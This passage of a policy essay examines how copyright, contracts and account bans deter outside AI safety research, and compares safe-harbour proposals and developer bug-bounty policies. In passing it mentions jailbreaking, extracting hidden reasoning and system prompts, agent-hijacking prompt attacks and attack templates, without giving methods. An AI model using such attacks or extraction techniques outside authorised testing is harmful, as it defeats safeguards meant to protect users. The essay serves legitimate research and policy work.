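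The NTIA accepted the researchers' account and concluded that section 1201 contributed meaningfully to the chilling effect, even though the terms of service also forbade much of the research. It reasoned that a breach of contract might lead to a much smaller penalty than a violation of the statute, so researchers willing to risk a breach might still be deterred by the statute. But the agency also thought the statute probably didn't apply to new accounts or rate limits, which would mean that some researchers feared a law they weren't breaking.

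Fear of legal action can stop research even when it is mistaken, but the government can reduce that fear by explaining the law. The exemption's supporters had asked for such an explanation if they couldn't have the exemption itself, and Perlmutter's analysis provided it on most points. HackerOne wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had lessened the legal risk but gave less protection than the company had wanted.

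### Counting abandoned projects

Abandoned projects don't appear in journals, but surveys can find some of them. In September 2023, at the request of Reuters, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about the social network X. The researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. A majority feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

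The survey still doesn't isolate the effect of legal risk. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that summer, but it had also ended free access to its data for academics and begun charging up to $42,000 a month. Many of the projects would have stopped at that price even if X had promised never to sue. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and those with cancelled projects may have been more willing to. Anyone running a similar survey of AI researchers would need to ask which obstacle came first and whether the project would have gone ahead without it.

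### Warnings, subpoenas and unanswered requests

When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it emailed warnings to some users who had tried to reveal the model's hidden reasoning. It told them to stop and warned that they could lose access to the model, but didn't threaten to sue. Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that paid people for finding AI flaws, said he received one of the emails after trying several jailbreaks.

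In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring plans, demanding documents and communications. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of them, the Midas Project, said the subpoena had made it hard to get insurance. That is a serious problem for a small organisation, and a testing group could face it too. But these organisations mainly campaigned on policy, and the subpoenas did not concern ownership of prompts or outputs.

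*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) is a clearer case of narrowed research. It examines how the wording of instructions affects attacks on AI models. The researchers tested only models that a licence or an institution permitted them to test. They asked several companies for permission to test closed models, received no response and left those models out. The main experiments therefore used five models with downloadable weights, and the researchers repeated some of them on one commercial model family that they were authorised to test.

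The authors discuss this choice under the heading of terms of service, so contracts evidently mattered to them. They don't say whether they feared a lawsuit or losing their accounts, or thought it wrong to proceed without permission. Whatever their reason, the findings may not hold for the closed models that the companies never gave them permission to test.

Other researchers, apparently facing similar contracts, read the rules more generously and went ahead with testing. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (June 2026) reports 793 trials of AI agents that use a web browser. The researchers attacked every model through its official API and stated that they had complied with the terms of service. A company's lawyer might disagree, because several leading developers forbid customers to get past safeguards. The researchers also released 56 attack templates, which never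 succeeded against the leading models but worked 6–7% of the time against weaker ones.

### Copyright and secrecy claims in security research

Evidence of legal deterrence is better in ordinary computer security. In 2016 a working group convened by the NTIA published a survey of 414 security researchers, 60% of whom said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey relied on volunteers and asked about disclosure, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much research people abandoned. In the same survey, 92% said they generally did coordinate disclosure in some way, so many respondents worried about the law and reported flaws anyway.

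Individual cases show more clearly how copyright and secrecy claims can stop a publication. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues broke several technologies for protecting digital music. The researchers withdrew their paper from a conference that April after the recording industry sent a letter warning of liability under the DMCA. They presented it in August, after they had sued for a ruling that publication was lawful and the industry had said it would not sue them.

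In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found security flaws in copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs. He delayed publishing them for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA, even though no one had sued him. Customers remained exposed to the flaws during the delay.

In 2013, Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the English High Court against publication of a paper on a chip that stops thieves from starting cars. The researchers had worked out the chip's secret algorithm from software sold online. The judge thought the software's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed. The case is similar to a trade-secret claim over a leaked system prompt, because the dispute was about where the information had come from as well as what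 the researchers wanted to publish.

These cases show that intellectual-property and secrecy claims can delay or suppress safety findings, even when researchers eventually publish. The evidence about AI doesn't yet include a comparable case. Nobody in the 2024 proceeding identified an AI project that section 1201 had stopped, and the proceeding wasn't designed to collect evidence about ordinary copyright or trade-secret claims. Midjourney's warning concerned copyright, but the company acted against Southen by closing his accounts. Researchers have documented suspensions, contractual restrictions and unanswered requests for permission in much more detail than any attempt by a developer to claim ownership of their transcripts or findings.

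## Safe-harbour proposals

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would take no legal action over good-faith research that followed stated rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also not suspend or restrict the researcher's account for that work, which a promise not to sue would not prevent.

They released an open letter with the paper, urging companies to make both promises. The letter had more than 350 signatories, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a proposal to Congress published by the Federation of American Scientists. In the letter, the signatories complained that people who test ordinary software can rely on companies' promises, clear norms for reporting flaws and a Justice Department policy, while people who test AI for safety have few such protections.

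### The two promises and the researcher's duties

Longpre and colleagues drafted both promises as text that a company could copy into its policy. In the legal promise, the company agrees not to threaten or bring legal action against people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It also agrees not to bring DMCA claims for bypassing technological protections, to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

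The technical commitment is weaker because the company promises only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It also agrees not to limit research on the grounds that the results may hurt its interests. It offers an access programme with independent review of proposals, and an appeals process for suspended users. It restores an account if it finds that it penalised good-faith research.

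Both promises would cover any flaw in a system, including any output the company's usage policy prohibits. A study of racist answers would therefore qualify, whereas the Justice Department's charging policy protects only security research.

A company can waive only its own claims, so its safe-harbour promise wouldn't bind a prosecutor. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime even if done to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments publish clear guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours.

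In return for safe harbour, researchers must test only systems the policy covers and avoid violating privacy, disrupting services or destroying data. They must report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

The 90-day wait is a sensible answer to the worry that researchers will publish dangerous findings before anyone can fix them. It suits a working jailbreak prompt much better than an error rate. Reporting that a medical chatbot gets 7% of test questions wrong doesn't help anyone attack it, and patients would benefit from hearing it at once. The draft doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of finding, so a company could argue that every wrong answer is a vulnerability and that the researcher must wait to publish it.

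### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for a legal safe harbour is that companies give up the sole right to decide who is acting in good faith. Under their proposal, protection depends on what the researcher did, regardless of job or employer, and a court can review that afterwards if the two sides disagree. The drawback is that researchers can't be certain they are protected before they start.

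This design also addresses most concerns about misuse. The legal safe harbour does not protect someone who uses a chatbot to write malware, because it covers only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules. The technical safe harbour is riskier for the company, which has to decide within hours or days whether to leave a suspicious account open.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to make that decision. One is to let trusted outsiders, such as universities, approve researchers and give them access through traceable keys. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power and data with academics, could initially help choose the institutions. Longpre and colleagues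 concede that this would achieve little if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics.

The other option combines registration with appeals. Researchers would give the company their names, affiliations, account keys, topics and timetable before they began. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could immediately suspend the account if there was none. If the account was registered, they would check whether the user belonged to a recognised institution, whether the violations fitted the stated plan, and whether the user had broken the disclosure rules. A company that still had concerns could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

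These checks would make it harder for a rival to pose as a laboratory to distil a model, since it would need an institution to vouch for it. They would also exclude some honest testers. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, co-wrote the paper but had no university to vouch for him. Journalists and patients' groups could have the same problem.

Registration also creates a scientific problem, because the company learns which account is testing it. The company could give that account better answers than ordinary customers get, and the researcher would struggle to notice. An independent body could hold the registrations and release one only after the company had flagged the account. The paper doesn't propose this, but it would fit easily into the scheme.

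### Reporting one flaw to many companies

In March 2025, several of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* with specialists in software security and law. The paper focuses on what happens after someone finds a flaw. It recommends a standard report form, so that a company can reproduce a problem and judge its severity without a long exchange of emails. It also recommends that developers set up disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour.

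Its most original proposal is shared infrastructure that would pass reports of a flaw to everyone affected. A jailbreak prompt that works on one company's model often works on others, and hundreds of products may run on the same model. A researcher who reports to only one developer leaves the rest exposed, but reporting to all of them means dealing with many different policies. A coordinating centre could send the report to all of them and set a single publication date.

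That would reduce the danger of a premature leak, but it would also give the report to companies that have made the researcher no promises. GitHub's bug bounty for ordinary software handles this problem well. GitHub doesn't share even non-identifying details of a report with an affected third party until that party has promised not to take legal action against the researcher, and it shares the researcher's name only with written permission. A centre for AI flaws could adopt the same rules.

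### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and sells AI red-teaming, so it stands to earn more if companies invite more testing. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal officer, had helped write *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Customers can adopt the text by changing a setting, which adds a badge to their programme's page.

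A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith AI research as authorised and exempts it from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". It promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing the technological measures that protect the system. If a third party takes legal action, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith.

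HackerOne's definition of good faith includes testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as for a flaw or vulnerability. Testing for wrong medical advice would therefore qualify even if no hacker could exploit the error. The researcher must design the work to avoid harming people and must use the results primarily to promote security or safety. IBM's safe harbour for security research also requires testers to avoid harming IBM (IBM, 2025). HackerOne's text does not require researchers to avoid harming the company that adopts it, which matters because a company will usually lose some customers after an accurate report on a bad product.

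HackerOne lists conduct that may fall outside the definition, such as withholding findings until someone pays, or training on a system or duplicating it to create a competing product. The second example addresses companies' worry that rivals will use the safe harbour as cover. A university that trains a small model to grade answers should be safe, because the grader doesn't compete with the chatbot. A start-up that sells such a grader would be wise to ask first, as HackerOne recommends in doubtful cases.

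The text doesn't mention account suspensions. A company could hardly justify suspending someone for breaking a rule it had just exempted them from, but many terms of service let it close an account without giving a reason.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guidance page for customers, says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. These principles are missing from the safe-harbour statement that the company adopts, and a researcher would be safer if it included them.

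The guidance also explains that adopting the safe harbour doesn't change what a programme covers. A company could display the badge even if its programme excludes the chatbot a researcher wants to test. HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for security research to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version.

Once a company has adopted the AI text, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes a hasty withdrawal less likely but not impossible. The statement protects research "reported to us while this program is active", so a company that closed its programme in the third month of a four-month study could say that the promise no longer applied. The researcher could fairly reply that American courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer. The company would also struggle to argue that access it had authorised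 at the time was unauthorised.

The statement covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the maker of the medical chatbot adopted it, the developer of the underlying model would not be bound. That developer could still object that the 3,000 questions broke its own terms, and it could pressure the chatbot company by threatening to cut off its access to the model.

### What developers had promised by late 2026

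HackerOne's launch announcement named no company that had adopted its AI safe-harbour text. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing, and neither responded to a request for comment. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network itself, and some may work as few as five to ten hours a year.

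Of the companies whose policies Longpre and colleagues compared in 2024, Cohere came closest to welcoming adversarial testing. It allowed deliberate stress tests and attacks on its API if testers reported harmful outputs immediately, but it made no explicit legal promise. A year later, Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but it wrote its own safe harbour for its bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it considers, in its "sole determination", a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It generally presumes good faith if researchers obey the rules. The programme covers flaws in infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or invented facts. People can report those problems by email, but the policy doesn't clearly extend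 the safe harbour to such reports.

Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The old version still covers vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed, but this doesn't protect someone who has spent three months on a study and hasn't yet reported anything.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* separately pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Accepted participants get free access to a model and a set of dangerous biology questions to test on it. They must sign a confidentiality agreement. They may not describe the safeguards, and they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Keeping a working method for getting biological weapons advice secret is easy to defend, but never telling the public that the method existed is harder to justify once it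 no longer works.

In a July 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research into "model issues", including jailbreaks and hallucinations, although it would not normally pay for such findings. The rules took precedence over other agreements in a conflict, so they should have overridden the terms of use's ban on bypassing safeguards. Researchers had to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised their release. OpenAI aimed to do this within 90 days, but researchers still could not publish if it took longer.

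OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It pays for reports of other specific dangers and of attacks that hijack an AI agent through text the agent reads, if the attacks work at least half the time. General jailbreaks remain excluded, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. A tester can also earn a reward for reporting a way to evade account bans, but a suspended researcher who used the same method to finish a study of medical errors could face a computer-access claim. The announcement contains no promise about legal action.

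**Other developers.** A bug bounty shows which reports a company wants, but does not by itself protect researchers from punishment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared programmes in July 2025. Google accepted reports of prompt attacks and training data extraction, but not jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, and DeepSeek had no bounty. xAI, now SpaceXSI, listed an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems, separate from its bounty on HackerOne.

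These policies give the medical researcher little protection. A company may thank people who email it about bad answers, but providing a contact address doesn't waive its legal claims or prevent it from suspending their accounts.

### Proposals for US legislation

Companies may have promised about as much voluntarily as their lawyers will allow. Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government required them to. Klyman's group wanted Congress to act in two ways.

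The first proposal builds on a 2023 law that required the US Defense Department to create a bug bounty for the AI models it uses. That programme covered only security flaws, and the draft amendment would add "unsafe model behaviors". It would also require the department, where appropriate, to ensure that its contracts allowed participation. A developer seeking government business would then find it harder to use its terms to keep testers out. The amendment would not protect someone testing a product that the department doesn't use.

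The second proposal would protect researchers more widely by extending the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill whose Section 9 would have created a safe harbour for research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues thought Section 9 probably excluded AI services such as OpenAI's API. They drafted wording for the bounty but not for this safe harbour, which left the most difficult questions open, such as who qualifies and whether the protection covers trade secrets. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

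Klyman and colleagues dismissed the objection that more testing could be dangerous, writing that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because although a skilled intelligence service might well find a jailbreak without help, a published prompt also reaches people who could never have found one. Longpre and colleagues were more careful in the original paper, saying that the trade-off needed more study. The better answer to the objection is that a statute can require researchers to delay publication, as good disclosure policies already do.

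In June 2025, an expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, comparing them to existing protections for security testers. Rishi Bommasani, another of Longpre's co-authors, helped write the report. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, took up its ideas on transparency and whistleblowers but contains no safe harbour for outside testers.

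The safe harbours that Maldonado suggested adding to the US House's distillation bill would make it less of a threat to researchers. But they would limit only the new federal penalties, so a company could still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account.

Unlike a company's promise, a statute could bind prosecutors, publishers and every company in a supply chain, and a company couldn't withdraw it by editing a web page. Belgium has had a law of this kind for ordinary computer security since 2023. It lets people look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they do no more than necessary, promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's agreement. This gives a public body a say over publication, which is preferable to leaving the decision to the company with the faulty product. But the law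 concerns vulnerabilities in computer systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a study of bad medical advice from an AI model.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in protecting outside evaluators of the most capable models. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to those models after release. This includes access to versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' chains of thought, including reasoning hidden from ordinary customers.

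Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing their findings. This amounts to both of the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The usual limit of six weeks is shorter than the 90 days OpenAI aims for, and Anthropic's bug bounty sets no deadline.

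The safe harbour in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a weakness, which is that developers decide which evaluators qualify. They publish the selection criteria but also apply them, so a company can comply while turning away its fiercest critics. Someone who tests the same model through an ordinary account has no clear claim to the protection. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

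The code addresses systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Wrong advice about paracetamol is not a systemic risk, and the company that sells the medical chatbot may not have developed a general-purpose model. If a signatory punished a researcher, the researcher would probably have to complain to the EU's AI Office, because the code doesn't give evaluators an obvious right to sue.

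### What each promise would waive

The table compares the four most detailed texts. A "general promise" is one to take no legal action that doesn't name the particular claim.

| Claim or sanction | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Anthropic's bug bounty | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | General promise | General promise | General promise | General promise |
| Trade secrets | General promise, but testers must delete confidential data | General promise, but taking sensitive data may forfeit it | General promise, but testers may not keep data | General promise |
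| Section 1201 | Waived by name | Waived in substance | General promise | General promise |
| Computer access | Research counts as authorised | Research counts as authorised | General promise | General promise |
| Contract | Conflicting terms waived | Limited exemption from conflicting terms | General promise | General promise |
| Account suspension | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, with appeals | No promise | No promise | No technical retaliation |
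| Third parties' rights | Not waived, but the company vouches for the researcher | Not waived, but the company vouches on request | Not waived | Not waived |

The safe harbours in the table differ in whom they protect as well as in what they waive. Anthropic's promise applies mainly to people looking for faults in its infrastructure and code, while the EU code's applies mainly to evaluators with access under the scheme. The safe harbour in the first column is still only a proposal.

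All four texts name or imply the legal claims that matter during testing. None mentions ordinary copyright infringement or trade-secret misappropriation, which matter most when the researcher publishes. The general promises not to take legal action should cover both. But each promise applies only if the researcher follows rules about confidential material, which could remove much of the protection.

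### Publishing system prompts and transcripts

None of these texts expressly permits a researcher to publish a system prompt. Suppose the medical chatbot's maker adopted the wording of Longpre and colleagues, and the chatbot's reply to question 40 included what appeared to be its system prompt. The researcher wasn't looking for the prompt, so has not broken the rule against intentionally accessing confidential data. But if the prompt counts as confidential data exposed by a vulnerability, the researcher must stop testing, report it and delete all copies. Read literally, this requirement would end the study with 2,960 questions unasked and destroy the evidence.

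The researcher could argue that the rule is meant for things like patients' records, which is a reasonable reading of Longpre's draft, since it refers to data "belonging to others". That argument would have been harder to make under OpenAI's 2024 rules, which expressly included "confidential OpenAI data". OpenAI's newer programme also treats outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning as flaws to report, so a researcher who published a leaked reasoning trace could expect OpenAI to object.

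HackerOne's text is slightly more permissive. Under it, "exfiltration of sensitive data" may be inconsistent with good faith, which leaves open whether a prompt is sensitive and whether copying it from a chat window is exfiltration. The researcher can ask the company beforehand, but a cautious company will usually say no. The EU code's conditions on data cover users' information, not the developer's instructions. An evaluator who quoted a system prompt to explain a dangerous failure would therefore have a decent argument for protection under the code, unless the developer's disclosure procedure or access agreement prohibited quoting it.

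In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues accept that companies will want to protect their intellectual property, and that this becomes harder as more researchers gain access. They leave the solution to future work. A rule that allowed short extracts after the company had had time to remove any passwords would address most of the security concern, though some companies would still object to losing a commercial secret.

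Transcripts are easier, because they consist mostly of the researcher's own questions and of model replies that nobody owns under American law. But the waivers might not cover publishing them. HackerOne defines good-faith research as "accessing or using" an AI system for testing and similar purposes. A company could argue that posting 3,000 transcripts is neither, and that a ban on publishing results therefore still applies. The researcher could answer that, under the same definition, people are also expected to use what they learn to promote safety, which usually requires sharing it. Adding a sentence that permits publication would avoid the dispute.

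Anthropic's rules are stricter about keeping material. Its bug bounty policy forbids testers to "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" any data they collect. This makes sense for customer files exposed by a flaw, but taken literally it would stop researchers from keeping transcripts. The separate jailbreak programme bars participants from publishing their successful attacks without consent, but allows Anthropic to store, share and publish indefinitely everything they submit.

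A company offering a safe harbour cannot give permission on behalf of a book publisher or a volunteer whose words appear in a transcript. It could only confirm that the research was in good faith, which might help the researcher's reputation and perhaps a fair use defence.
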